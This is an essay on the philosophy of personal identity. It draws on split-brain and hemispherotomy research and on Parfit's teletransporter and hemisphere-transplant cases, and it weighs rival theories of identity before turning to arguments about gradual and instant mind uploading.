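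### A centimetre of fibres

Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, tested four patients from a new group in Germany. Three had a completely cut corpus callosum, and the fourth, a man called BT, still had about a centimetre of fibres at the back. Fernandez (2025), in *New findings in split-brain science*, explains that BT's surgeon had meant to cut everything but stopped because an artery was becoming dangerously congested.

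The researchers touched a patient's finger and asked him to show the place on the same hand or the other one. They also asked patients to name objects by touch and to say how many fingers someone was holding up to one side. The table gives the number of correct answers out of total attempts.

| Task | BT (1 cm spared) | NR | TJ | LJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locate a touch on the same hand | 10/10 | 7/8 | 26/26 | 3/4 |
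| Locate a touch on the other hand | 10/10 | 3/8 | 4/30 | 0/3 |
| Name an object in the right hand | 5/5 | 5/5 | 6/6 | 4/5 |
| Name an object in the left hand | 4/5 | 3/5 | 0/1 | 1/5 |
| Count fingers on the right | 4/4 | 4/5 | 3/3 | not tested |
| Count fingers on the left | 4/4 | 2/5 | 0/3 | not tested |

The researchers gave TJ only one object to name with her left hand, because she insisted she felt nothing there. Yet she could locate touches on that hand if she answered with the same hand. When she tried to copy a pattern with coloured blocks, her right hand could not even make a square, and she said something was wrong with her eyesight. Her left hand then copied five of six patterns correctly.

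Bekir and colleagues conclude that the classic findings hold and that cross-cueing may explain Pinto's results. Their case is strongest for TJ. NR named three of the five objects in his left hand, when guessing would have given about one, but the researchers classed this as chance because there were so few trials. They tested these patients between six months and three years after surgery, whereas Pinto's patients had lived with a divided brain for decades, so both teams could be right about their own patients.

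BT showed no disconnection on any task, although the researchers had expected the surviving fibres to carry visual information and little else. Santander, Bekir and colleagues scanned the patients for *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* and found that activity in the two hemispheres remained widely coordinated when some fibres had survived. Only complete cuts disrupted it severely. Earlier patients with a similar remnant showed some disconnection when tested within a few months of surgery. BT's brain had had about six years to reorganise, and he may also have kept more fibres than they did.

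If there was one subject before BT's operation, it would be hard to argue that there are two now. Michael Miller, one of the researchers, told Fernandez that connecting the critical region at the back might be enough for unified consciousness. This goes further than the tests, which measured how well BT could use information from one side to respond with the other. The tests do suggest that we can't estimate the number of subjects from the proportion of fibres cut.

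### A hemisphere cut off from the body

In a more drastic operation, hemispherotomy, surgeons disconnect a diseased hemisphere, or a large part of one, from the rest of the brain. They leave it in the skull with its blood supply, but it can no longer receive signals from the eyes or move a hand. The child recovers and lives with the other hemisphere. If the isolated tissue contained a second subject, that subject could not communicate with anyone.

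Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, looked for signs of a second subject of experience in ten children. Surgery disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of them and a large region at the back of the brain in three. The researchers recorded the children's brain waves while they were awake, before surgery and between about seven months and three years afterwards. They measured how steeply the strength of the waves fell from low to high frequencies. The fall is steeper in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than during wakefulness.

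After surgery, the slope of the EEG power spectrum became steeper in the isolated cortex of all ten children. Compared with recordings from 44 healthy children, activity in the isolated cortex resembled deep sleep with few or no dreams, while activity in the connected hemisphere resembled wakefulness. Colombo and colleagues take this as provisional support for the view that the isolated cortex has little or no awareness. They are cautious because people woken from deep sleep sometimes report dreams, and because people with Angelman syndrome, a rare genetic condition, can be conscious despite strong slow waves.

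The connected hemisphere had also lost its connection to the other hemisphere, but its waves did not slow significantly. Colombo and colleagues infer that the isolated cortex changed because it had lost input from deeper structures, such as the thalamus and brainstem. *Integrity of Corpus Callosum Is Essential for the Cross-Hemispheric Propagation*, a study of sleep in split-brain patients, fits this explanation, since cutting the corpus callosum did not make one hemisphere sleep without the other.

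In *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026) report contrary evidence from scans of 26 people after hemispherotomy. Eight had enough healthy tissue in the isolated hemisphere to analyse. There, the regions of the default-mode network, which become more active when people daydream or remember, were still active together. Bauer and colleagues regard this as necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. Colombo and colleagues add that the network can persist in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, so it is weak evidence that anybody is daydreaming in the isolated half.

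### How many subjects a split-brain patient is

The philosopher Elizabeth Schechter argued in 2018 that a split-brain patient has two subjects of experience but is only one person. One subject sees "key" and the other sees "ring", and each can act on what it sees. They make up one person partly because neither thinks of itself as anyone other than the whole human being. On this reading, the patient's ordinary social life is compatible with there being two subjects, since subjects with the same body, memories and plans would have good reason to cooperate.

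In *The Split-Brain phenomenon revisited* (2017), Pinto, de Haan and Lamme defend the rival view that there is one conscious agent whose perception is split. De Haan and colleagues compare this to watching a film whose sound and picture are out of sync. The viewer still experiences both together. In the same way, a patient might see the key and the ring together without being able to compare them. Anyone can have a similar difficulty with two shades of blue on opposite walls, seeing both but being unable to say whether they match.

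The two readings therefore differ on whether the patient sees both sides *together*. If she does, there is one stream and one subject, but if she doesn't, there are two streams even if we call her a single agent. A patient's report that she saw nothing on the left seems to support Schechter, but de Haan and colleagues suggest that such patients may have meant they saw something they couldn't identify. This is plausible for a faint flash, but less so for TJ, who denied feeling an object in her hand.

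In *Brain Bisection and the Unity of Consciousness* (1971), Thomas Nagel rejected both answers. He thought the right hemisphere's responses were too intelligent to come from a mindless machine, and that patients' behavior in daily life was too well integrated for them to be two people. He also rejected the idea that they have one mind which becomes two during experiments, because flashing words on a screen does nothing to the brain that could create a second mind. He concluded that these patients do not have any whole number of minds. De Haan and colleagues illustrate the idea with "one and a half first-person perspectives", but Nagel doubted whether we can count such minds at all and did not propose a fraction.

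On an intermediate reading, the patient has two streams of experience that overlap, like those of the two aliens whose brains shared some tissue. The patient's awareness that something flashed on the left might belong to both streams, while only one contains the word "key". This fits the finding that patients can usually detect and locate things anywhere in view.

Theories of consciousness conflict on how many subjects a split brain contains. Integrated information theory predicts two, because each hemisphere handles far more information internally than it exchanges with the other. Global workspace theory seems to predict two as well, since each hemisphere can broadcast information within itself. Recurrent processing theory, which ties consciousness to signals looping back within the brain's sensory areas, allows a single mind to have experiences that it cannot combine. Clear evidence of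 one subject would count against the first two theories, but until such evidence exists, anyone who uses them to settle the question must assume that they are right.

### Two brains that are joined

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born joined at the head, are the opposite case. Their brains overlap and are connected by a bridge of tissue. Schwitzgebel and Nelson note that the sisters have different personalities but can each report what the other is sensing. For instance, if one sees a toy hidden from her sister, the sister may be able to say what it is.

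This could happen in two ways. A signal from Krista's eyes might produce one experience in Krista and a similar one in Tatiana, as one broadcast produces sound from two radios. Or a single experience might belong to both twins, a possibility that Bostrom leaves open. We can't tell which is right from reports of what the twins can see, because Tatiana would name the toy in either case. Schwitzgebel and Nelson's sources on the twins are a documentary, a magazine article and papers by philosophers, rather than controlled experiments like Sperry's.

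Even so, the twins make it hard to insist that one subject can never have direct access to another's experience. They also show that two physically connected brains need not form one person. Krista and Tatiana are two people, with different tastes and tempers, even though their brains share a connection that the hemispheres of a split-brain patient lack.

### Dividing a brain and copying one

Some lessons from these patients apply to Ruth and her duplicate. A patient's sincere report that she feels like one person does not establish that there is one subject, because if there were two, the one who could speak would probably say the same. We also cannot count subjects by counting bodies or skulls. If Schechter is right, a new subject can begin to exist because two parts of an existing brain have stopped sharing information.

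But dividing a brain differs from copying a mind in ways that matter for counting subjects. The hemispheres have different skills and receive different signals, so when a surgeon separates them, their contents differ. That difference is the main evidence that there might be two subjects, since the patient's answers can differ only because one hemisphere receives "key" and the other receives "ring". Two Ruths who match from moment to moment would always give the same answers, so the test with four options would show perfect agreement even if they were two subjects with no connection. We therefore cannot use split-brain research to decide between Duplication and Unification.

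Cutting the corpus callosum differs from putting the insulator into Bostrom's wire, although both remove a route by which one half could affect the other. The halves of the wire were already carrying the same signals, whereas the halves of a brain were doing different jobs and helping each other, so the operation takes something away from each hemisphere. Copying leaves the original intact and gives the duplicate a whole brain with its own brainstem. We therefore can't infer from the sleeping cortex of a child after hemispherotomy that a duplicate would be unconscious. The finding would matter more if the technicians copied only Ruth's cortex and left out the deeper structures that keep it awake.

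These patients also tell us little about survival. Whether there are one or two subjects after the operation, both hemispheres stay in the same body, so the family never has to ask which subject is the patient. Philosophers who want to raise that question have to imagine surgeons giving each hemisphere its own body.

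## The teletransporter, and the original left alive

Parfit imagines that operation in *Reasons and Persons*, but he begins with a machine that copies a whole person. A traveller steps into a cubicle on Earth and presses a green button. A scanner destroys his body while recording the exact state of every cell, and sends the record to Mars by radio. Three minutes later it reaches a machine called the Replicator, which builds an exactly similar man out of new matter. About an hour after the traveller pressed the button, a man wakes up on Mars. He remembers pressing it, and he has the cut on his lip from that morning's shave.

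The traveller makes many such trips, but one day he presses the button and stays awake. He walks out to complain, and the attendant hands him a card explaining that the New Scanner records people without destroying them. If he waits an hour, he can use the intercom to talk to himself on Mars. A man in a white coat then tells him that the New Scanner damages the heart, and that he should expect to die on Earth within a few days, although he will be quite healthy on Mars.

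Parfit calls this second story the Branch-Line Case. Here the replica seems to be somebody else, because when the traveller on Earth pinches himself, the replica on Mars feels nothing. The replica tries to console the traveller by promising to love his wife, look after his children and finish the book he is writing. The traveller recently said similar things to a dying friend, and he now finds that they help very little.

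The second story differs from the first only on Earth, where a body survives the scan. On Mars, the Replicator receives the same kind of record and builds the same kind of body from it, and the man who wakes up gets his memories in the same way. So it is hard to see how the machine could have taken the traveller to Mars on his earlier trips but only made another man like him this time. Parfit, in *The Unimportance of Identity*, reports that people disagree even about the first story, with some regarding the machine as the fastest way to travel and others thinking that anyone who used it would be making a terrible mistake.

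The American philosopher W. V. Quine doubted that stories like these can teach us much. Our words serve the needs we have had so far, and he saw no reason to expect "same person" to have a definite meaning in circumstances nobody has met. Parfit replies that most of us react to the stories with strong beliefs about ourselves, not about words, though he thinks some of these beliefs are false.

### Guy Fawkes twice

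In the Branch-Line Case, the traveller (*x*) cannot logically be both the man on Earth after the scan (*y*) and the man on Mars (*z*), although each is psychologically continuous with him. If *x* = *y* and *x* = *z*, then *y* = *z*. But *y* is dying and *z* is healthy, so they are two different men.

Thomas Reid used this kind of objection against Locke in 1785. If one being's consciousness could pass to another, he wrote, then "two or twenty intelligent beings may be the same person". Williams made it into a general argument in the 1950s. In the passage that Futility Closet's *Guy Incognito* (2011) reprints, a man named Charles claims to remember the life of Guy Fawkes. Everything historians can check is right, and some of what they can't check explains facts that had puzzled them. If this means that Fawkes has come back to life in Charles's body, he could also come back to life in the body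 of Charles's brother Robert at the same time.

Williams argues that Charles and Robert cannot both be Fawkes, because they would then be the same person. We could say that one is Fawkes and the other is merely like him, but we would have no way to tell which. The best description is that both have mysteriously come to resemble Fawkes. Williams sees no reason to describe Charles differently if he alone had changed.

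Williams took this to favour the body over memory as the basis of identity. Pomona College's *Physical and psychological fission* (1999) discusses whether bodies escape the problem, since a body might also be split into two working halves. Williams later answered that anyone who traced the history of such a body would find the point where it split, whereas nothing about Charles would lead an investigator to Robert. This is a real difference in what investigators can find out, but it doesn't obviously tell us who survives.

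### One brain in two bodies

The hemisphere transplant puts more pressure on bodily accounts, because each person who results has part of the original brain. Parfit, in *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, builds up to the case in steps:

1. If surgeons moved his whole brain into the body of his identical twin, he would survive with a new body, just as people survive with a new heart.
2. People survive the loss of one hemisphere.
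3. So he would survive if surgeons moved one hemisphere into his twin's body and destroyed the other.
4. Now suppose he is one of three triplets. His body is dying, his brothers' brains are beyond repair, and the surgeons give one of his hemispheres to each brother.

Two men wake up, each remembering Parfit's life and believing he is Parfit. The story assumes that Parfit's hemispheres have the same abilities and that surgeons could divide the lower brain, which he expects will always be impossible. He thinks this obstacle doesn't matter, because only the division of a stream of consciousness might have been impossible in principle, and he believes that has already happened in split-brain patients. Pinto's later experiments make it less certain that it has.

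Parfit sees only four possible outcomes. The first is that he does not survive. But either transplant alone would have saved him, so he asks, "How could a double success be a failure?" The second and third are that he is only one of the two men, but the hemispheres are exactly alike, so it is hard to see what could make him one rather than the other. If he had a soul, it might end up in one body at random, though nobody could ever discover which.

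The last possibility is that he survives as both. Parfit allows that one person could have two streams of experience for a while. He imagines taking a physics exam with a device that lets him disconnect his hemispheres by raising an eyebrow. Each hand tries a different method, and after ten minutes he reunites his mind and writes out the better answer. He would remember doing both calculations. If we count subjects by streams, there were two subjects during those ten minutes, but it would be strange to say that two new people appeared and then vanished.

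The two triplets, by contrast, never reunite. Years later they might meet as strangers and play tennis, and we would have to say that a man was playing against himself without knowing it. We could say instead that the two men together make up Parfit, as three crowns make up the Pope's crown. But if they fought a duel and one died, it would be unclear whether this was murder or suicide, and how many people were left.

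### Forbidding branches

Philosophers have proposed several ways out of the contradiction. They give different answers about the traveller:

| View | Body destroyed, one replica | Body unharmed, one replica | Body destroyed, two replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity without branching | He wakes on Mars | He ceases to exist | He ceases to exist |
| Closest continuer | He wakes on Mars, if a replica is close enough | He stays on Earth | He ceases to exist |
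| Two people sharing a past | He wakes on Mars | There were two travellers, and one stays on Earth | There were two travellers, one for each replica |
| Branching identity | He wakes on Mars | He continues in both | He continues in both |
| Bodily or animal continuity | He dies | He stays on Earth | He dies |

The most common proposal adds a condition to the psychological account, so that a future person is you if she is psychologically continuous with you and nobody else is. This avoids the contradiction, because when there are two candidates, neither is you.

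Williams objected that whether you are a certain future person should depend only on how you are related to her, not on what happens to somebody else, and that something so important should not depend on a trivial fact. In Parfit's illustration, the traveller's record reaches Io, a moon of Jupiter, as well as Mars. As long as the scientists on Io ignore the record, the traveller is alive on Mars. If they later build a second replica, the traveller ceases to exist when that replica wakes up. A new person takes over his body on Mars, and nobody there notices anything. A physical account with a no-branching clause has the same result for the transplant. Parfit wakes up in his brother's body if a surgeon drops the second hemisphere, but doesn't wake up at all if the surgeon transplants it successfully.

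Olson points out that the clause also makes a harmless scan fatal. On this view, Ruth ceased to exist while lying unhurt in the scanner, and neither of the women who woke afterwards was Ruth. For all we know, Martians are secretly scanning us and building copies. Any of us could then cease to exist at any moment, and a new person with our memories would take our place. The clause avoids a contradiction, but Olson says this cannot be the whole explanation, because the second copy has no effect on the first.

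An obvious reply is that Ruth survives the harmless scan as the woman with her body, and that branching is fatal only when the branches are equally good. Most people would agree about Ruth. But on the psychological account, people can travel without their bodies, so Olson asks why having the same body should matter once there is a copy. It seems to matter only because the theory would otherwise give the wrong answer.

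Pruss tries to show that the psychological account fails even when only one person results. He describes a machine, the Combiner, that reads the brains of two people, A and B, one bit at a time, and writes a single brain from them while destroying the originals. Where the two bits agree, it writes that bit. Where they differ, it opens a sealed envelope and copies A's bit if the letter inside is X, or B's if it is Y. On the psychological account, A survives if the letter is X, and B survives if it is Y.

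Now suppose the two brains match exactly. The machine never opens the envelope, so everything that happens is the same whichever letter is inside. Pruss finds it absurd that an unread letter could decide who survives. One could reply that A and B have fused, and that neither survives a fusion. But then, with an X in the envelope, A would survive if B's brain differed slightly from his but not if it matched, although the machine would write exactly the same bits in both cases.

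### The closest continuer

In 1981 the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed that you are whichever future person continues you most closely, provided the continuation is close enough. The man on Earth has the traveller's body as well as his mind, so he is a closer continuer than the replica. If the scanner destroys the body, the replica may be the closest continuer.

In an example from the blog kafamkarisikdegil (2010), workers replace every plank of a ship over the years, while somebody stores the old planks and later reassembles them into a second ship. One ship now has an unbroken history and the other has the original wood. If these count equally, neither ship is the original.

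Nozick denies that identity depends only on how two things are related to each other. As a counterexample, he supposes that three members of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers, flee to Istanbul and go on meeting, believing that the others are dead. They seem to be the Vienna Circle. If they then learn that nine others have been meeting in America, it seems that the larger group was the Circle all along. An exchange in The New York Review of Books treats this example as a direct challenge to the principle he rejects. Slors (2004), in *The Closest Continuer View Revisited*, defends Nozick's view as a serious theory of what persons are, not just a practical way of deciding whom to call the same person.

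The example may not apply to people. The philosopher Alex Byrne remarks that if builders gradually replaced every brick of a family home, only a professional metaphysician would care whether it was the same house, whereas his own survival seems of the greatest importance. We can let facts about America determine which group deserves a name, but it is much harder to believe that facts about Io determine whether somebody on Mars is still alive.

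The view also gives the traveller a strange reason to want his body destroyed. With the New Scanner, he is the man on Earth and dies within days, whereas the old scanner would destroy his body at once but give him forty years on Mars. On this view, if he learned about the heart damage in time, he should ask for the old scanner.

### Two people who share a past

The philosopher David Lewis tried to defend the view that identity is what matters by arguing that there were two travellers from the start. On his view, a person is spread out in time as a road is in space, and consists of many short-lived parts called stages. Two people can share their early stages, just as two roads can share a stretch before they divide. In the Branch-Line Case, we can call the travellers Ernest, who dies on Earth, and Marcus, who lives on Mars. Until the scan, every stage of Ernest is also a stage of Marcus.

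*Survival and Identity*, an online guide to Lewis's paper of the same name, explains how this avoids the contradiction. A person is a collection of stages that are all psychologically related to one another, and that is not part of any larger collection of this kind. The traveller's stage in the cubicle is related to later stages on Earth and to later stages on Mars, but those two sets of later stages are not related to each other. So there are two people, who overlap but are not identical. We can still say that one man entered the cubicle if we count people who share their stage at that time as one.

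This makes the number of people depend on the future. A person who will divide next year is already two people, though nobody could tell by examining her. In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, Parfit compares this to claiming that East and West Germany were already different nations before 1945.

Lewis argues that the traveller's wish to survive comes true because the stage in the cubicle belongs to somebody who goes on living. Parfit's main objection is that this is "the wrong person", since the person who goes on living is Marcus, and Ernest wanted to be the one who survived.

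Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, replies that Ernest could not have had that wish. He and Marcus shared a single thought before the scan, and one thought cannot be both a selfish wish for Ernest and a selfish wish for Marcus. The most they could want was "let us survive", which could mean that at least one of them should survive or that both should. The wish that both survive fails because Ernest dies. But Marcus shared that wish, so it fails for him as well, even though he plainly got what matters in survival. Lewis concludes that the wish that counts is for at least one of them to survive, and it comes true.

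Lewis accepts that people who don't expect to divide must have this plural wish too, which is surprising, since few of them would recognise it. His reply also applies only up to the scan. After the scan, Ernest has thoughts that he doesn't share with Marcus, and when he hears about his heart he can have a wish to live that nothing on Mars will satisfy.

In *All the World's a Stage*, Ted Sider describes Lewis's solution but prefers to identify people with the stages themselves. On his view, one traveller enters the cubicle, and he "will be" on Earth and "will be" on Mars because he is suitably related to later stages in both places. This makes the travellers simpler to count, but it means that, strictly speaking, no person lasts longer than a moment.

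### Letting identity branch

Michael Cerullo defends branching identity, the view that the traveller continues in both men. He is interested in whether a stream of consciousness continues, and he thinks philosophers have ruled out by definition that it could continue in two people. He suggests that a future person continues your stream if she has at least half of your psychological structure, a threshold he bases on people who live with one brain hemisphere. He admits that branching is hard to imagine, but so is a fourth dimension of space, and we can easily follow stories in which a time traveller meets his earlier self.

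Unlike the clause against branching, this view makes survival on Mars independent of what happens on Io. But the relation it describes is not numerical identity, because it connects the traveller to two men but does not connect the two men to each other. A defender has to say either that the traveller is literally two men, which brings back the contradiction, or that each man continues him without being him. The second answer is close to Parfit's view.

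Someone who thinks persons are repeatable, like novels, can say that the men on Earth and Mars are two tokens of one person. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* uses this distinction between type and token to allow branching in an account of legal and moral responsibility. But the type can survive even if the man on Earth dies, just as a novel can survive the destruction of one copy.

### Two Wittgensteins

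Olson raises a different problem that doesn't depend on having two candidates. Suppose the British and Austrian Wittgenstein Societies both have a scan of Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain from shortly before his death in 1951. The British want a replica to answer their long list of questions about his work, because they think the man himself has suffered enough for philosophy. The Austrians want to bring back the man himself to attract foreign visitors.

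The Austrians want Wittgenstein himself and the British want only a replica, but both societies would run the scan on a computer, and neither could do anything differently to get the result it wants. Yet there is surely a difference between a person and a replica of him, just as there is between the Rosetta Stone and a perfect copy made today. On Lewis's kind of theory, the difference is partly verbal. The computer would contain a being that began in 1889 and another that began when the program started, and which of them we call a person would depend on how we use the word. If persons are repeatable, both societies would get Wittgenstein, and the British would be upsetting him.

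Olson thinks this problem and the branching problem both stem from something deeper. Neither is unique to computers, since both also arise for the transporter in *Star Trek* and for Shoemaker's machine that copies one brain's states into another. He also thinks that replacing a brain with a computer bit by bit would largely avoid them, but he doubts anybody believes a person could move into a computer gradually but not all at once.

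He argues that the deeper problem is that we are material things, and a material thing can change all its matter over time but not all at once. If we are animals, as we appear to be, the scanner leaves the animal on Earth, whether alive, injured or dead. Nobody could point to a computer and say that it was once a microscopic embryo. The same holds if we are brains. The traveller therefore died on his first trip to Mars, and both societies get a replica. The New Scanner merely let its user live a few days longer.

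The view that we are animals or brains gives a clear answer to every version of the teletransporter, but it has trouble with brain transplants. If we are animals, then moving Parfit's brain into his twin's body moves an organ from one animal to another, and the man who wakes up with Parfit's memories is his twin. Most people would find that hard to accept. If we are brains, Parfit goes with his brain, but if the brain is divided, there are again two candidates for being Parfit.

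Some philosophers answer that a person consists of the same matter as an organism without being that organism, as a statue differs from its lump of clay, so the person might pass from one body to another. Olson says they merely assert that persons can survive without keeping any of their matter. He takes more seriously the idea that any material things, however scattered, make up a further thing. On this view there is an object consisting of Barry Manilow's nose, Plato's fourth year and Yugoslavia, and another consisting of the traveller until the scan and his replica afterwards. Something would therefore go from Earth to Mars, but it might not be a person. Olson suggests it is a person only if the traveller has the same kind of reason to care about its later stages as we have to care about our own futures.

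### Whether identity is what matters

Parfit thinks that neither man who wakes up after the transplant is him, and that this is not bad news. He compares the operation to the split in the French Socialist Party in 1881. Once we know who left, who stayed and what each group did next, there may be nothing more to find out by asking whether the old party survived as one of the two new parties or ceased to exist. In the same way, if there are no souls, the four possible outcomes of the transplant are really four descriptions of the same outcome. "Neither is me" is the best description because it distorts our idea of a person least.

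His argument that identity is not what matters then goes as follows:

1. If surgeons had transplanted only one hemisphere, Parfit would have survived as the man who received it.
2. His relation to that man is just the same when the other transplant also succeeds.
3. In that case, neither man is Parfit.
4. So he can lose his identity and still keep everything that makes ordinary survival worth having.

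Someone who regarded division as death would be like a person who learns of a drug that doubles his remaining years and thinks it would kill him. The only difference is that after division, the extra years run at the same time. Parfit admits that division has drawbacks, since the two resulting men would both want to write the same book, and the woman he loves could not give each of them her undivided attention. But one could become a novelist and the other a philosopher.

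Parfit says that what matters is relation R, which consists of psychological continuity and the more direct connections of memory, intention and character, with the right kind of cause. This lets him keep a version of Williams's first requirement, that whether my relation to a future person contains what matters depends only on the two of us, even though whether we call it identity may depend on somebody else. He suggests that both men might deserve punishment for Parfit's crimes.

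Unlike identity, the direct connections come in degrees, even in ordinary lives. A woman of thirty shares more memories and plans with herself at thirty-one than with herself at eighty. Parfit concludes that she need not be irrational if she cares less about her old age, although saving for it is still in her interest.

Parfit (1987) applies the idea to the Branch-Line Case and says that the traveller's prospect is "about as good as ordinary survival". This is harder to accept than his conclusion about the transplant, and the argument above doesn't establish it. Each triplet has half of Parfit's brain, whereas the replica has none of the traveller's. Someone who thinks the brain matters can agree that dividing isn't like dying and still refuse to press the green button. Extending the conclusion from the transplant to the teletransporter requires Parfit's further claim that it doesn't matter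 what causes the psychological continuity.

Olson tests this claim with a thought experiment. Kidnappers will scan your brain without harming it and build a computer person psychologically just like you. They will then torture either that person or the human being with your body, and you choose which. If relation R is what matters, you should be indifferent, since both are equally related to you psychologically. Olson says that even if he were completely selfish, he would far rather they tortured the computer person. Parfit could reply that this is the attitude he wants to change, and Olson isn't very confident that his reactions show what is in his interest. But the original stays alive in this case, as the traveller does in the Branch-Line Case, and Parfit needs a reason to override Olson's reactions.

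Pruss says that if he were about to be executed, he would take little comfort in an exact twin on a distant planet who would carry out some of his plans. Parfit can agree, because the twin, like the coincidental double in China, doesn't stand in relation R to Pruss, whereas the replica on Mars does stand in that relation to the traveller.

Other critics, drawing on Kant, argue that even if Parfit is right about what persons are, we have good practical grounds for setting his theory aside when we deliberate. Anomaly (2008), in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, examines these replies and concludes that they fail. Lewis thought no one could credibly deny that identity is what matters, because anyone who did would find it hard to believe their own philosophy. Parfit accepts that his conclusion is hard to believe but does not think that makes it false.

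Step 2 of Parfit's argument assumes that what matters cannot depend on a third person. Olson reported that none of Parfit's many critics had questioned this, but Savage (2018) does in *What Matters in Survival*. Savage accepts that identity may not be what matters but argues that what matters still requires one continuing life, so dividing would destroy it. This explains why a double success could be a failure, but it brings back the problem of Io. The man on Mars would have what matters only until the scientists there built a second replica, even if he never heard about it.

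## A brain replaced piece by piece

Many people who would refuse to step into Parfit's scanner think they could survive having surgeons replace their brain with electronics a little at a time. The patient could stay awake and talk to the surgeons, and nobody would take her whole brain apart at once. But if she can survive this, it is hard to say why a quicker operation with the same result should kill her.

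Chalmers sorts such procedures by their speed and by what happens to the original. In instant uploading, technicians scan a whole brain and start the computer model at once. In gradual uploading, they replace the brain's parts over time. Destructive uploading destroys the original brain, while non-destructive uploading leaves it intact, as when the technicians ran Ruth's scan on a computer without harming her.

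The usual example of gradual uploading is nanotransfer. A tiny robot attaches to a neuron and records its behavior until it can simulate the neuron. The robot then takes the neuron's place, and the procedure moves on to the next one. The robots could do the neurons' work inside the skull, or send the signals by radio to a computer that does it elsewhere.

### Dave's hundred months

Chalmers imagines that surgeons replace 1 per cent of the brain of a man named Dave with a silicon circuit that does exactly what the old tissue did. They replace another 1 per cent every month, and after 100 months none of the original is left. One per cent of a human brain is about 860 million neurons, so even at this pace they would have to replace more than 300 a second, day and night. If Dave<sub>0</sub> is Dave before the first operation and Dave<sub>*n*</sub> is the person after *n* months, the argument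 runs:

1. For every *n* below 100, Dave<sub>*n*+1</sub> is the same person as Dave<sub>*n*</sub>.
2. If so, Dave<sub>100</sub> is Dave.
3. So Dave<sub>100</sub> is Dave.

Step 2 uses only the rule that if *x* is *y* and *y* is *z*, then *x* is *z*. Anyone who rejects step 1 has to say that one of the operations killed Dave. The surgeons could divide that operation into smaller and smaller ones, and we could ask each time which one was fatal, until the answer was the loss of a single neuron. But all of us lose neurons, so we might also be dying without knowing it.

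Chalmers sees no good reason to say instead that Dave dies gradually, surviving almost completely from one month to the next but less and less over the years. Ordinary brains also replace their matter over the years, and we don't think this is slowly killing us.

He then speeds the process up. Suppose the surgeons finish within hours, and Dave stays conscious throughout. Replacing a few neurons shouldn't interrupt his consciousness, so it continues from each moment to the next and therefore from start to finish. There is then a single stream of consciousness, which Chalmers takes as a very strong reason to think that Dave is still there at the end. It is hard to see what changes when the hours become minutes and the minutes become seconds. At the limit, the surgeons replace the whole brain at once:

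1. Dave survives gradual uploading.
2. If he survives gradual uploading, he also survives instant uploading.
3. So Dave survives instant uploading.

Chalmers also gives an argument for the opposite conclusion. Suppose technicians uploaded Dave yesterday without harming him. There are now two conscious beings, BioDave, who has the old brain, and DigiDave, who runs on the computer. Most people would let BioDave keep Dave's house and friends, and would explain this by saying that he is Dave and DigiDave isn't. So:

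1. In non-destructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave when the old brain survives, he is not Dave when the technicians destroy it.
3. So in destructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.

The two conclusions contradict each other, so at least one of the premises is false. Chalmers thinks supporters of uploading should answer as Parfit would, by saying that Dave survives as both BioDave and DigiDave although he is identical to neither. He thinks opponents should say that the intermediate stages carry a person from one brain to the next, and that instant uploading has no such stages. He leans towards optimism and would be happy to undergo gradual uploading, but he would hesitate before destructive uploading.

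### Gradual faxing

Goldwater doesn't count piecemeal replacement as uploading, because nothing leaves the head. He also denies that surviving it would be a reason to expect to survive instant uploading. If we replaced the parts of a sheet of paper one by one, we might still have the same sheet, but however fast we did it, we would not be faxing it. He adds that replacing parts is not a way to escape bodily death. A man whose body has lost every cell he was born with has not outlived his body, even if some of the new parts are artificial.

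Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, regards this as a dispute about a word, since gradual replacement might still greatly extend somebody's life. Chalmers's argument depends on a series of faster and faster replacements, not on the word. Even if the surgeons replaced every neuron at once, they would still be replacing parts inside Dave's skull. Goldwater's distinction therefore separates replacing a brain in place from building one somewhere else, and doesn't show that speed matters.

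The distinction is also harder to apply if the robots use radio. After 100 months, a computer across town would do all Dave's thinking, and it could continue after his body died. Goldwater could say that all the parts of Dave's brain are now outside his head, and that nobody has sent his brain anywhere. But Dave would then have outlived his body just by having parts replaced, which Goldwater thinks is impossible.

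### The moment when the new system begins

The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider object that an uploaded person might be in Australia at one moment and in the United States at the next, without passing through the places between. They doubt that a person, or any other substance, can move like that. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, answers with the example of Yale University, which moved to New Haven in the early eighteenth century. A decree could have moved it instantly. Corabi and Schneider mean their objection to apply even if people are wholly physical. In that case, Chalmers argues, a person is no more a basic ingredient of nature than a university is, and it isn't clear why only the university could move that way.

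Corabi and Schneider say that gradual uploading has the same problem, because there must be a "dramatic moment" when the computer puts the data together and the new system begins. Chalmers replies that they misunderstand the procedure. Dave's brain is first 99 per cent tissue and 1 per cent silicon, then 98 and 2, and it works throughout, so nobody has to start anything at the end.

They also argue that if gradual uploading preserves Dave's stream of consciousness, technicians could make it continue in two places at once. Chalmers points out that the early silicon parts can do nothing without the rest of the brain. If there were two sets of these parts and one was only a backup with no effect on the brain, the backup would not be part of Dave's brain. If both sets helped to run the brain, they would belong to a single system. The technicians might eventually separate them into two independent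 brains, but that would be branching, which would raise the same questions as splitting Dave's brain while he was awake.

These replies work for gradual replacement, but they make it harder for Chalmers to treat instant uploading as the same process done faster. Unlike gradual replacement, uploading from a scan has a moment when somebody starts a new system that has never worked together with the old one.

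### Jack's last operation

Kurzweil tells a similar story about a man named Jack, who begins with a hearing implant and then gets devices that improve his vision and memory. His friends are impressed, but they still recognise his self-deprecating humour and silly grin. Eventually he has his whole brain scanned and replaced with electronic circuits. Kurzweil asks where we could draw the line between Jack and somebody else, and concludes that he is Jack throughout.

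Hauskeller objects that the same reasoning would show that we can never get rid of a heap of sand by taking away one grain at a time. Some changes are also sudden. Water cooled from 20 degrees Celsius one degree at a time stays liquid until it begins to freeze. A self might likewise survive many replacements and then disappear at some critical point. Hauskeller thinks this point is probably Jack's last operation, because the earlier ones preserve him through a change, while the last one tries to copy him.

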